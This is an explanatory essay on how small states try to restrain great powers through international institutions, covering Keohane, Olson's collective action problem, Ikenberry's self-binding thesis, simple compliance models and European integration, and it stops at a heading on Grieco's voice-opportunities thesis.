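# How small states try to bind great powers through international institutions and law

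## What is a small state, and how did Keohane think it could restrain a great power?

In international relations, a great power is a state strong enough to shape the international system on its own, and a small state is one too weak to do so. Most states are small. In *Small States in World Politics*, Radoman (2018) attributes their growing number in the twentieth century to decolonization, wars of secession and the break-up of federations such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. Few of these states can match a great power's army or economy, but great powers' decisions affect them all, and many have looked for ways to restrain a stronger state without fighting it.

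One such way is binding, in which a small state tries to tie a great power into organizations and rules that the great power can't leave or break without harming its own interests. The usual image comes from Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, in which the tiny people of Lilliput tie down a sleeping giant with many thin cords. The American political scientist Robert Keohane brought this image into the study of small states in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), a review essay in the journal *International Organization*. He took the idea for his title from Stanley Hoffmann's *Gulliver's Troubles*, a book about American foreign policy from the great power's side, but his essay focused on the small states.

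### Agreements with no government above them

Within a country, courts and police can enforce a contract, but states have no world government to enforce their agreements. A treaty is a legally binding written agreement between states. An international organization is a standing body that states set up, usually by treaty, with members, procedures and a staff; the United Nations is the best-known example. Keohane (1998), in *International Institutions*, uses "institutions" to mean both the rules and the organizations that help carry them out. Neither treaties nor organizations have a police force that can make a great power comply. When a great power breaks its word, other states can protest, retaliate or stop cooperating, and the whole case for binding depends on whether those responses hurt enough.

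Whether a weak state can hope to restrain a great power depends on what one means by power. Rom, Hidaka and Bzostek Walker (2022), in *Introduction to Political Science*, define power as a state's ability to bring about the outcome it prefers in a given situation. By this definition, a small state can have power on a particular issue even if it is weaker overall. Radoman also reports a distinction, which she takes from Raymond Aron and Hans Mouritzen, between the power to influence one's surroundings and the power to avoid being influenced by them. Small states mostly want the second, defensive kind. They rarely hope to direct a great power's policy, but they do want the great power to leave their borders, trade and elections alone.

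Two more terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked what people do when an organization they belong to disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. For states, exit means formally withdrawing from a treaty, an organization or a court's jurisdiction. Voice means arguing, voting, proposing amendments and filing complaints from inside. A complaint carries more weight when it comes from a member who could credibly leave and whom the others would miss.

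An organization may have little reason to exist after a great power leaves, but its other members may hardly notice if a small state does. Small states therefore depend on voice far more than great powers do, and they have an interest in rules that make voice easy for themselves and exit difficult for great powers. But a great power can also stay in an arrangement and ignore its rules, which is called override, and making exit difficult does not prevent this.

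### Binding, balancing and submission

Suppose a small country lies downstream of a great power on a shared river and fears that its neighbour will divert the water. It could try balancing, which means buying weapons or finding another great power to protect it, so that the neighbour has to fear the consequences. It could choose submission, accepting the neighbour's terms and supporting its foreign policy in the hope of keeping enough water. Or it could press for a treaty that includes every other country on the river and sets up a joint commission to publish flow measurements. Diverting the water would then mean publicly breaking a promise to several states and endangering whatever the neighbour gets from the treaty, such as shipping rights. The treaty would discourage this one act without making the small country stronger or requiring it to submit.

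Alliance theories have largely left out this option. Radoman complains that they offer small states only two choices: protection by a bigger state or the risk of standing alone. Non-alignment, the Cold War policy of joining neither bloc, is a more positive name for the second choice. She describes it as a way of hiding from the great powers' attention, though this protects a small state only as long as they ignore it.

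Balancing has a drawback for a very weak state. Sweijs (2010), in *The Role of Small Powers in the Outbreak of Great Power War*, reports the argument that a small state can join or desert an alliance without dramatically changing the overall balance. A great power that a small state relies on may also have other aims. Great powers have at times used weaker states as bargaining chips with one another, and Sweijs cites the partitions of Poland by Russia, Austria and Prussia in 1772, 1793 and 1795, and the piece of paper on which Stalin and Churchill divided Europe.

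The same weakness can push a small state to side with the stronger party early. Scholars call this bandwagoning, and it can verge on submission. Sweijs gives the example of the central European and Baltic states that aligned themselves with the United States and NATO soon after the Cold War. Those governments attached themselves to the strongest state in the world, gained protection against Russia, and entered an organization in which that state had made promises to them. One decision can combine all three strategies, so the fact that a small state joined an organization doesn't reliably show its motive.

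### How small is small?

Great powers are easier to define than small states. Sweijs follows the political scientist Jack Levy, who defines them as states that play a major part in international security. They have interests across a continent or the globe, can project military force beyond their borders and defend their interests more aggressively than other states do. Other great powers treat them as equals, and a congress, organization or treaty may formally recognize their rank.

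Scholars have found small states much harder to define. Keohane reviewed several recent books, including Robert Rothstein's *Alliances and Small Powers* (1968) and David Vital's *The Inequality of States* (1967), along with work on alliances by George Liska and Robert Osgood. Rothstein and Vital had each proposed a definition. Other reviewers, including Milsten (1969) in *Small powers*, also discussed the two books together.

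Vital defined a small state as one with at most 10 to 15 million inhabitants if it was economically advanced, or 20 to 30 million if it was not. This test is easy to apply, but Sweijs objects that the limits fit only the twentieth century and that population does not translate reliably into power. The seventeenth-century Netherlands, for instance, had few people but generally counts as a great power of its time. Vital himself later moved to a looser scheme that separated what a state has, such as its inhabitants, from the importance it acquires through world politics. Vietnam mattered enormously to the United States in the 1960s for reasons other than the size of its population.

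Rothstein instead defined a small state as one that cannot provide for its own security and must rely on the help of others. Such a state has little room for manoeuvre and little chance to correct a mistake, and its leaders believe they cannot change its weakness. Radoman explains that Keohane rejected this definition because nuclear weapons had made every state insecure. By 1969 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could protect its population from the other's missiles, so a definition based on insecurity would have counted the two strongest states as small.

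Keohane sorted states into four classes by what their leaders think the state can do to the international system, meaning the general pattern of power and rules among states. The leaders of a *system-determining* state believe it can shape the system decisively by itself; the United States and the Soviet Union were the clear cases in 1969. A *system-influencing* state, such as Britain or France, cannot dominate the system but can influence it by acting alone. A *system-affecting* state, such as Canada or Sweden, can achieve little alone but something in a small group or through an international organization. Keohane's small states are the *system-ineffectual* ones, such as Iceland, which cannot make a significant impact either alone or in a small group.

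Radoman points out that Keohane criticized Rothstein for classifying states by how they see themselves, then put self-perception into his own definition. The two perceptions differ, since Rothstein's concerns danger and Keohane's concerns influence, but the objection has some force because leaders misjudge their position. A government with an inflated idea of its own importance would move up a class without gaining any military strength, and one that had never tried to form a coalition might rank itself too low. The objection is also supported by Vital's favourite case, Czechoslovakia in 1938. He held that it behaved like a small power because it gave in to pressure from bigger ones, and that nobody would have seen it as one had it resisted successfully.

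Unlike a count of inhabitants, the definition makes groups and organizations part of what smallness means, which is a large advantage for studying how small states try to bind great powers. On this account, Canada and Iceland differ in whether a handful of partners is enough to get results. A handful is never enough for a system-ineffectual state, which must work through very large groups to have any effect on the system.

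Other scholars doubted whether the category was useful. Baehr, in his 1975 review article *Small States*, concluded by Sweijs's account that a label covering so many states loses its value as a tool of analysis. Håkan Wiberg went further and argued that nearly every state is small in terms of security. More recent authors have tended to stop looking for a threshold. *Small States Reconsidered* defines smallness by state actors' shared understanding of who is small, while Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, discusses relational views alongside material and ideational ones. On a relational view, a state is small in relation to another state. Sweijs also takes this view, applying the term wherever the gap in power between two states is substantial.

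The relational view is probably the most useful of these for studying binding. A state with 40 million people may be large compared with its island neighbour and small compared with the United States, so anyone who claims that it has restrained a stronger state needs to name that state.

### Why the weak like large organizations

*Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) lists three reasons for small states to prefer multilateral organizations, meaning bodies in which many states deal with each other under common rules. They reduce the power asymmetry between members, lower the costs of diplomacy and constrain large states. The savings are important because a country with a few hundred diplomats cannot keep embassies in every capital that matters to it, but it can send a delegation to New York and meet nearly every government in the world in one building.

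The asymmetry shrinks because the same procedures apply to states of every size. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so Iceland's counts for as much as America's. In an assembly, a small state can at least hear a proposal, speak on it and vote, whereas two great powers bargaining in private can settle its future without consulting it. Radoman cites Heiner Hänggi's argument that a state that stays outside international institutions makes itself weaker relative to others, because it gives up a source of strength that comes from dealing with them.

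It is harder to explain how a large majority of weak states can constrain strong ones by passing General Assembly resolutions, because most of these resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states as a treaty does.

Keohane thought small states could restrain a great power by influencing opinion about what states may properly do. In a note, Keohane cites the debates and resolutions on non-intervention at the Assembly's twentieth session, which opened in 1965, as examples of "collective dogma creation". Non-intervention is the principle that no state may interfere by force or pressure in the internal affairs of another. The Assembly's weaker members have reason to like this principle. They have little prospect of intervening in a great power's affairs, so a general ban would restrict them very little and protect them a good deal.

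Keohane tied the point to an article by Inis Claude, a scholar of the United Nations, on what Claude called collective legitimization. Claude meant that the organization gives political approval and disapproval, and that governments care about receiving them. A majority can pass resolutions declaring a certain kind of act wrong, and repeat them until diplomats treat the declaration as the ordinary standard. A great power that then commits the act has to explain itself, claim an exception or deny the facts, and may lose votes, bases or partners that it wanted for something else. If it can foresee those losses, it has some reason to hold back.

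Any of these steps can fail. The governments voting in the majority might do the same as the great power if they could. The great power may not want anything that the offended states can refuse. *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012) describes a traditionalist school of thought that points to nuclear deterrence and the Vietnam War as signs that military power still matters in world politics. A traditionalist would doubt that a non-intervention resolution could stop an army. The resolution could not do so on its own, but it might change the consequences the army's government faces afterwards. Any such effect would have to be measured case by case.

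Keohane remarks in another note that great powers, too, can often use international organizations to help carry out their policies towards small states. In his example, peacekeeping lets a great power combine involvement with withdrawal, because the organization sends soldiers while the great power keeps its own at home. An assembly's approval also makes an act easier to carry out, and a great power with many friends can win that approval as well as anyone. In Swift's picture only the giant is tied down, but real organizations also constrain their small members.

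### The dilemmas in the title

Small states can hope to move the system only in large numbers, and large numbers cause two difficulties.

A small state's influence within a coalition is diluted as the coalition grows. If three states draft a common proposal, each has roughly a third of the say over its wording, but with sixty states each has about a sixtieth, and the text will be whatever most of them can accept. A country mainly worried about its fishing grounds may spend a year helping to pass a resolution about something else. But three states are unlikely to worry a great power, and a group becomes strong enough to matter at about the size where no member can steer it.

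The other difficulty is that each small state is tempted to let others do the work. Keohane cites the standard account of this problem, Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson wrote about public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide them. A rule that restrains a great power is a public good. If sixty small states campaign for a ban on intervention and win it, a sixty-first that stayed quiet benefits too.

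Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of the sixty states can contribute one unit of diplomatic effort, and that each unit makes the eventual rule worth 0.1 units more to every one of them. Each unit then brings the group 6 units of benefit (60 × 0.1). If all sixty contribute, each gives 1 unit and receives 6, a net gain of 5. But a state gets back only 0.1 from its own unit, so it is better off by 0.9 if it contributes nothing, whatever the other fifty-nine do. If every government acts on this calculation, nobody contributes and there is no rule.

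If contributing costs a member *c*, and each contribution is worth *v* to each of the *n* members, the group gains from a contribution whenever *nv* is larger than *c*, but the member who makes it gains only if *v* is larger than *c*. When *c* lies between *v* and *nv*, everyone wants the contribution made, but no one has a selfish reason to make it. Adding members widens that range, so the expansion that gives small states enough weight to be heard also increases the number of cases in which they will fail to act.

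Keohane also cites "An Economic Theory of Alliances" by Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, which applies this reasoning to common defence. The largest member of an alliance has the most to lose and will pay for a good deal of defence even if its partners contribute little. The partners know this, so they do contribute little. Small states allied with a great power can therefore rely, up to a point, on the great power's spending.

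A coalition meant to restrain a great power has no member with the resources to carry the others, because the state that has them is the one the coalition is trying to restrain. A middle-sized state with enough at stake, such as Canada or Sweden, might take on a larger share of the work, and this may be where Keohane's system-affecting class matters most for small states. But that is a lot to ask, since the coalition's leader is also the easiest member for the great power to punish.

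Sweijs argues that each additional player makes bargaining more complicated, and that a treaty with many parties is also harder to verify and enforce once it is agreed. Some small states will have only a slight interest in seeing the terms carried out, and these states are the most likely to leave that work to others.

This suggests that small states should do better at making rules than at enforcing them. A delegation can vote for a resolution in an afternoon, but a small economy that cuts trade with a great power for violating the resolution may lose its main customer. The calculation above applies fully here, because each government would prefer that another go first. An organization can reduce the problem by fixing dues in advance, keeping a permanent staff and scheduling votes, but it can't easily make sixty governments share the losses from a trade war.

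### Leading the elephant

Two years after the essay, Keohane published "The Big Influence of Small Allies" in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, in which small states have more success. In the opening lines, reproduced in an online University of the West Indies bibliography, he compares the United States to an elephant yoked to a team of lesser animals. Besides its alliances with five major industrial powers, it had mutual defence pacts or close political ties with almost forty countries, "the badgers, mice and pigeons" of world politics. In many cases, he wrote, these countries had managed to lead the elephant. Fifty years later, in *Influencing the United States*, James sorted the tactics of such allies into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and political and institutional bonding.

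An ally in this position has less need of a coalition of sixty, because it has something the great power wants or because the great power fears losing it. Sweijs notes that during the Cold War the United States worried that abandoning one small ally would set off a chain of further losses, and an ally that knows this can ask for a great deal. But influencing a great power is different from restraining it. The ally's influence doesn't make the great power gentler towards states outside the alliance, and the ally may use it to draw the great power further into a quarrel. Sweijs counts the Korean War among the results of the American fear of losing allies.

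### What nobody had tested

*Lilliputians' Dilemmas* is a review that sorts states into classes and gives reasons why the weakest should want international organizations but find them hard to use. Keohane did not set out to compare how great powers behave with and without such organizations, so the essay cannot establish whether the organizations restrain them. In one note he suggested that his emphasis on small states' influence over great powers may come from the study he was then writing on that subject, and from authors' natural tendency to think their questions important.

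Half a century later, Radoman surveyed the field and found that students of small states still had not shown how and when smallness matters. Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024) observe in *The power of the "weak" and international organizations* that international relations theory still tends to concentrate on great powers. Their paper introduces a journal issue on how weak states use international organizations to advance their interests and resist pressure from stronger ones.

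Part of the reason is that restraint is hard to observe. A great power that keeps to a rule may do so because the rule binds it, or because it already intended to do what the rule requires. Great powers have a large say in which treaties are made and can decline to sign those that would hurt them, so we would expect a long record of compliance in either case. The informative cases are those in which a great power wanted to do something that a rule forbade and had the means to do it anyway.

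## Why would a great power accept rules that restrain it?

Great powers have often signed agreements that limit what they may do to weaker states, and have sometimes proposed them. In self-binding, a strong state chooses to accept such limits in return for the cooperation of weaker ones. The best-known explanation starts with the period after great wars, when the gap in power between the winner and other states is unusually wide.

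### The victor's bargain

In *After Victory*, John Ikenberry (2000) asks what a state does with the power it gains by winning a major war. He calls this power a windfall. The victor's enemies are exhausted, the old rules have collapsed, and for a few years the victor can get its way on many questions. It can dominate other states by using its strength to win each dispute, abandon them and withdraw, or try to build an order that they will keep supporting.

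Building an international order appeals to a victorious government that looks ahead, because its power advantage shrinks as defeated countries rebuild and allies recover. Rules that the victor writes while it is strong can keep benefiting it after the others catch up, so it gives up some gains now for longer-lasting gains later.

But the victor needs weaker states to take part, and they have reasons to hesitate. They fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and it could promise to do neither without meaning it. They may also expect its power to fade, in which case they could do better by waiting. To win them over, the victor has to offer something they value immediately, and it can do so by limiting its own conduct. It agrees to consult them, act through common procedures and commit troops or money that it could otherwise withdraw. In return, the weaker states accept an order that suits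 the victor and stop looking for ways to resist it.

The arrangement then becomes hard to undo. Companies invest on the assumption that markets will stay open, armies train under a joint command, and officials build careers on making the system work. A government that leaves loses much of this and has to find substitutes. Ikenberry calls such institutions "sticky" and compares the order they support to a constitution. The losers of an election can accept defeat when they know that the winners can't use office to shut them out permanently. In the same way, a weak state can accept a strong one's power if the rules limit how the strong one can use a temporary advantage.

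Ikenberry expects the bargain to work best when the gap in power is very large and the states are democracies. When the gap is large, the victor has more to trade and the other states have more reason to want limits on its power. He argues that democracies make more believable commitments because their decisions are easier to observe and foreign governments can press their case with many officials. Joseph Grieco called such chances to be heard "voice opportunities".

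Ikenberry's main case is the settlement after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods institutions for money and lending, a security treaty with Japan and other alliances in Asia. No earlier victor had been so dominant or built so many institutions. Britain had tried something similar on a smaller scale in 1815, but the governments involved were mostly undemocratic and could not make firm commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for instance, depended heavily on Tsar Alexander I's changing ideas. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919, and he blames its failure largely on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. By 1945 the gap in power was greater, and European governments were eager for American commitments.

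In Ikenberry's account, the United States tried to lock other states into the new institutions while keeping as much freedom of action as possible for itself, and it accepted limits partly to get them to join. The historian Alex Roland, reviewing the book, notes that Ikenberry describes Washington building two orders: a Western one in which rules and procedures would settle disputes, and another to contain the communist bloc with economic, political and military pressure. Glaser (2019) objects more broadly that the idea of a liberal international order concerns relations among the members and neglects their relations with outsiders. A great power's restraint towards its partners may therefore not protect a small state outside the arrangement.

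Another historian, J. M. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, doubted that the victors were as free to choose as the theory requires. Demobilization rapidly dissolved American military power in 1919, and in 1945 the United States could not counter the Red Army's presence in Eastern Europe. Some of what looks like restraint may have been a lack of means. Roberts also noted that nineteenth-century European statesmen despaired of British parliamentary governments because these could not commit their successors. This complicates the claim that democracies bind themselves more credibly, since voters can replace the leaders who made a promise, even a public one. Ikenberry returned to the theory in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), after the Iraq War and during what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order.

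### How much restraint is worth accepting?

A simple model of a repeated game, in which the same parties meet again and again, shows what the bargain depends on. Suppose a great power gets a benefit *b* each year from an arrangement with weaker states. By complying, it gives up *c* a year, the value of whatever it would have done without the rules. If it breaks the rules, it keeps the full *b* for that year, but its partners end the arrangement, and from the next year on it gets only its outside option *o*, which is what it can obtain without the arrangement.

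The great power also values a gain next year somewhat less than the same gain this year. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

Complying for ever is therefore worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ). Breaking the rules now is worth *b* this year plus δ*o*/(1 − δ) from all later years. The great power complies only if

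(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b* + δ*o*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives *b* − *c* ≥ (1 − δ)*b* + δ*o*, and rearranging gives

*c* ≤ δ(*b* − *o*).

If *b* = 10 and δ = 0.9, a great power that would get 4 a year outside the arrangement will accept a cost of up to 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4 a year. If it would get 9 a year outside, it will accept only 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.9. A state that would do nearly as well alone will accept very little cost, however valuable the arrangement is to it.

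A shorter time horizon has a similar effect. With *o* = 4 and δ = 0.5, the limit falls from 5.4 to 3. A president who expects to leave office soon, or thinks the arrangement will collapse anyway, may discount the future at least that steeply.

Milder punishment also lowers the limit on *c*. Suppose the partners suspend cooperation for one year and then resume it. The great power gains *c* by cheating and loses *b* − *c* − *o* the following year, so it complies only if *c* ≤ δ(*b* − *c* − *o*). With *o* = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is about 2.8. This is a serious problem for small states. Ending the arrangement for good would hurt them too, so they will be tempted to forgive, and the great power knows it. They also face the collective action problem that Keohane described.

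The condition is easier to meet when temptations are rare. If a great power with *o* = 4 and δ = 0.9 usually gives up 1 a year by complying, it could accept a single sacrifice of up to 45 to preserve the arrangement, because ending it would lose the power 5 a year for ever. With δ = 0.5, the limit is only 5. So a rule that seldom constrains a great power may survive a crisis in which the power would gain a lot by breaking it, if the government gives the future enough weight and doesn't expect another such crisis soon.

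The model is only illustrative, since nobody can measure the value of NATO to the United States in these units. It also assumes that everyone can see a breach, that the partners respond together and that a government weighs gains and losses like a single careful person. Still, it makes Ikenberry's argument easier to examine. His sticky institutions work by raising *b*, or by lowering *o* as the great power lets its alternatives lapse. A small state that wants to bind a great power has to change one of these quantities.

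### Binding a state before it becomes strong

In Ikenberry's account, a victorious state binds itself near the peak of its power. *European Integration as a Solution to War* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier 2005) is about a different situation, in which states that expect to decline try to bind a rising one. The declining states' alternative is preventive war, an attack on the rising state before it grows too strong to defeat.

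In one model, a rising state faces a coalition of states content with the status quo. The two sides divide something valuable, such as territory, and either could gain all of it by winning a war. The rising state is weak now but will grow stronger. It would promise moderation to avoid an attack now, but the coalition can foresee that it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

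A hypothetical example shows how the promise fails. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and fighting a war reduces the coalition's payoff by 1. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3 and a war next year with probability 0.7. If the coalition fights today, it can expect 0.7 a year forever, which is worth 7, or 6 after subtracting the loss from war. If it waits, the rising state will later claim 0.8 of the territory, because the coalition would rather keep 0.2 than fight on bad terms. Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to the coalition. The coalition therefore attacks, although a believable promise would have left both sides better off.

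An institution can prevent the war only by making the promise believable. It has to guarantee the coalition at least 0.6 a year, which is as good as fighting today. But the rising state could later get 0.8 a year by leaving. These claims add up to 1.4 when there is only 1 to share, and the shortfall of 0.4 equals the shift in the probability of victory. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier add that the institution must also compensate both sides for losing some control over their own affairs.

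They conclude that a binding institution must meet three conditions. It must create a gain for staying or a loss for leaving. That gain or loss must not shift the balance of power between the two sides. And each side's say in decisions must stay at its starting level, however much the rising state grows. The gain can be extra prosperity that would vanish if the institution ended. The loss can be a penalty for exit, such as the cost of rebuilding an army whose units and suppliers are spread over several countries. The members can also try to stop the shift in power itself by controlling the resources needed for war.

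Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier find all of these methods in the history of European integration. After the Second World War, France first tried to keep Germany weak. A French plan of 1946 would have capped German steel output and sent France an extra 20 million tons of German coal a year. In 1947 the Americans, who wanted a stronger Western Europe, insisted on more German production and made aid to France conditional on French agreement. France then changed its approach, and on 9 May 1950 its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to put all French and German coal and steel under a common authority, which would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, welcomed the plan because it would end the Allied limits on German industry and gave him a way to calm French fears.

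The European Defence Community, which France proposed later that year, would have made leaving harder by mixing national contingents in a single European army. Germany could not have acted alone without building a separate force. All six foreign ministers signed the treaty, but the French Assembly rejected it, partly because opponents thought its guarantees against Germany were too weak.

The European Economic Community relied mainly on gains from membership to get Germany to accept its rules. A French government spokesman told parliament that the Community would tie Germany to the West with "a thousand small linkages". This case is also the best evidence that Germany gave up something substantial. About 70% of German exports went to countries outside the Community's six members, and Britain was offering a wider free-trade area that suited German business better. Ludwig Erhard, the economics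 minister, wanted the British scheme, but Adenauer overruled him for the sake of relations with France.

The voting rules also fit the model. The largest members had equal votes in the Council, where the governments meet, whatever happened to their economies. Germany's share of the votes was 9% below its share of the members' combined output in 1952, and 16% below it by 1995.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier acknowledge that other parts of the record fit the argument less well. The coal and steel authority did not restrain German steel for long. The Community's payments to farmers and poor regions were too small to bind anyone very tightly. Ordinary gains from trade don't count as a bond either, because the other members were unlikely to close their markets completely to Germany if it left.

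The speeches, letters and memoirs of the time are good evidence that French, Belgian and Dutch leaders meant to bind Germany, and that Adenauer understood this. But they cannot show whether Germany would have become dangerous otherwise, especially with American forces on the continent. Germany also accepted the first of these bonds as a defeated country that needed its neighbours' consent to recover, so its outside option in the compliance condition was poor. The United States was in a far stronger position in 1945.

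The case suggests that timing and allies matter a great deal for small states. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg helped bind Germany before it regained its strength, and France, a much larger country with the same fear, led the effort.

### Do institutions add anything to power?

Realists, who see world politics as a competition for security among states, doubt that institutions restrain great powers. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on what states do. Because no state can be certain of another's intentions and a mistake may be fatal, each worries that its partners will cheat or gain more than it does. The strongest states create institutions to keep or increase their share of power. He saw NATO as an American tool for managing power against the Soviet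 Union, and he credited the balance between the two superpowers with keeping the peace in Europe. If he is right, *c* is close to zero in most real agreements, because great powers accept only rules that require what they would have done anyway.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that Mearsheimer had misstated their claim. They had argued that institutions make a difference "in conjunction with power realities", not that they override power. Institutions do this by giving states information about one another, making promises more credible and helping states to return favours and punish cheating. Keohane and Martin also asked why governments would put so much money and reputation into NATO, the European Union and the world trade system if these bodies changed nothing. They noted that in 1990 Mearsheimer had expected NATO to be at risk of falling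 apart, and the European Community to weaken, once the Soviet threat was gone, yet five years later both were expanding their membership.

A great power might invest heavily in an organization that binds everyone else, so its investment doesn't show that small states can restrain it. The research that Keohane and Martin cite is more useful. Ronald Mitchell studied oil pollution at sea and found that compliance depended on the kind of rule. Rules about the tanks that ships may use sharply reduced the deliberate dumping of oil, and he could separate their effect from other plausible causes. Martin studied the Falklands War of 1982 and found that the European Community helped Britain obtain sanctions against Argentina, because members could link the sanctions to a dispute about budget contributions. These findings count against the claim that institutions have no effect, but neither case required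 a great power to give up something vital for the sake of a weaker state.

Although their theory concedes much to power, Keohane and Martin still hold that two situations with the same power and interests can turn out differently because one has an institution and the other does not. Mearsheimer therefore went too far when he replied that realism had "swallowed up" the theory, a reply Logan quotes with approval in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*. The political scientist John Ruggie adds that realists consistently opposed the American policymakers who backed the United Nations, NATO and European unification, so American power alone evidently did not dictate a single policy.

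The effects of institutions are hard to test fairly because institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same. Keohane and Martin suggest looking for times when power shifted quickly and institutions did not. The end of the Cold War was such a time, and Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, used it to argue against the realists. America's alliances had outlasted the Soviet threat, and he attributed their survival to binding institutions and American restraint.

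Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised *After Victory* but doubted that institutions effectively limit a hegemon, a state far stronger than any other. He argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states", because an institution relies on the hegemon's strength to hold weak states to its rules and would have no means of binding the hegemon if it were independent. He thought that the alliances had lasted because the other industrial democracies did not fear American intentions. Ikenberry reports that others thought the United States was too strong for anyone to balance against. The survival of the alliances fits both of these explanations as well as the view that institutions restrained the United States, so it does not by itself show that the United States gave up anything it wanted.

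Ikenberry answers this kind of doubt by arguing that restraint is itself a source of American strength. In the closing passage that Roland quotes, he writes that the commitments American leaders resent have made their country's power durable and acceptable. The compliance condition gives this argument some support, because an institution can restrain a hegemon without an army of its own if the hegemon would lose valuable cooperation by breaking the rules. But the same condition supports Schweller wherever a hegemon can do almost as well alone.

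Robert Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the argument in 2002 in *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Jervis accepted that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought institutions influence states earlier, by shaping what leaders want and what means they have. He suggested that Germany has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO had met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. Even Soviet leaders felt some of this pressure. In 1981 the Communist Party ideologue Mikhail Suslov argued against sending troops into Poland, saying that the Soviet Union had invested too much in its peace diplomacy to change course.

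Schweller replied that such a claim is very hard to disprove, since one can always say that there would have been more violations without the institutions. He proposed a test. If Jervis was right, states should depart from institutional rules less often over time, even when the hegemon is in decline. If they depart more often as it declines, the hegemon was probably the reason they had complied. American withdrawals from international bodies since 2025 are relevant, though a departure by the hegemon itself is a harder test than the one he had in mind.

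He also listed American military operations after the Cold War, in Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, and asked whether this was the record of a bound hegemon. The list shows that institutions did not stop the United States from intervening abroad, but it does not show that the United States ignored them, because the UN Security Council had authorized several of the operations.

### Legitimacy and consent

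A great power that relies on force and threats has to keep devoting resources to them. It can lead with fewer resources if it has legitimacy, meaning other states believe that it has a right to its position and acts properly in it. Ikenberry takes this problem from the sociologist Max Weber, who asked how power turns into authority. Following the rules is one way to earn legitimacy. Legitimacy then gives the great power a reason to comply even when no one can punish it directly, because after a breach it may have to use resources to secure obedience that other states used to give willingly.

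Henry Nau argued that a great power's willingness to accept restraint depends on the identities of the states involved. Every government has some standard for when the use of force is legitimate. Where these standards match, as they do among the Western democracies, a weaker state need not feel threatened by a stronger one, and lasting institutions can develop. Where they differ, institutions will usually be weak. On this view, shared standards precede the institutions and explain most of the restraint. Schweller objected that he had no idea how to determine a country's identity, or how it would shape policy. The United States was a democracy both when it kept out of the world's affairs before the Second World War and when it led half the world afterwards.

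Nau may overstate the importance of identity, but part of his argument matters for small states. They can threaten a great power with a loss of legitimacy only if its leaders want their approval. A government may worry about disapproval from close allies but ignore the same criticism from a hostile majority.

Legitimacy also rests on consent, but a state's consent does not always mean that it gains by joining. In Ikenberry's account, weaker states join because membership leaves them better off than before. Lloyd Gruber pointed out that they may join because they can no longer keep the old arrangement. He attributed this to "go-it-alone power", the ability of some states to proceed without the others and so make staying out worse for them.

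A hypothetical small country earns 5 a year from trade with two large neighbours. The neighbours sign a pact that favours each other's goods, investors move across the border, and the small country's earnings fall to 2. Joining the pact on the neighbours' terms would raise them to 3, so the country joins. Nobody has threatened it, but it would still have preferred no pact at all. Its decision to join therefore does not show that the pact benefits everyone or that the large states made generous concessions.

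A great power in this position has a good alternative to an agreement, while the small state's alternative has just become worse. The compliance condition then allows very little restraint on the great power. Anyone who wants to show that a great power bound itself must therefore ask what the weaker members would have had if it had never proposed the arrangement, not just how many states joined.

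Even states with this power sometimes leave the losers some room to change the rules. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, asked why powerful founders so often write flexible rules. The European Monetary System, which linked several countries' exchange rates, explicitly allowed members to adjust those rates from time to time. Gruber suggests that founders may leave the terms loose on purpose, because governments change and a future opponent of the arrangement, perhaps in the founders' own countries, will be less likely to attack it if there is a chance to soften it instead. The usual explanation is that founders can't foresee everything.

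This modest kind of self-binding doesn't require generosity. The founders give up some control over how the rules are later interpreted because they want the arrangement to outlast their time in office. A small state that had little choice about joining can use this flexibility in interpretation to reduce its losses, although the great power can use it too and will usually have more lawyers.

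## What is the voice-opportunities thesis, and does European monetary union support it?

At the end of the 1980s, France and Italy wanted to replace the European Monetary System, Gruber's example of flexible rules. They were ready to give up their own currencies and share one with Germany, whose economy was stronger than theirs. Joseph Grieco, an American realist, tried to explain why.

The decision looked strange under neorealism, the kind of realism he worked with. Neorealists follow Kenneth Waltz in explaining states' behavior mainly by the distribution of power among them, and they expect states to guard their independence. A government that gives up its currency can no longer set its own interest rates or devalue, and it can't easily get either power back. Neorealists would expect France and Italy to keep their distance from Germany or look for allies against it.

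Some scholars thought the Europeans were joining forces against outside rivals, the United States and Japan. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007), in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*, objects that both countries were also fierce competitors in the 1970s, when European integration stagnated. Grieco also doubted that France was trying to balance American power, and he looked for an explanation in relations among the Europeans.

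### What Grieco claimed

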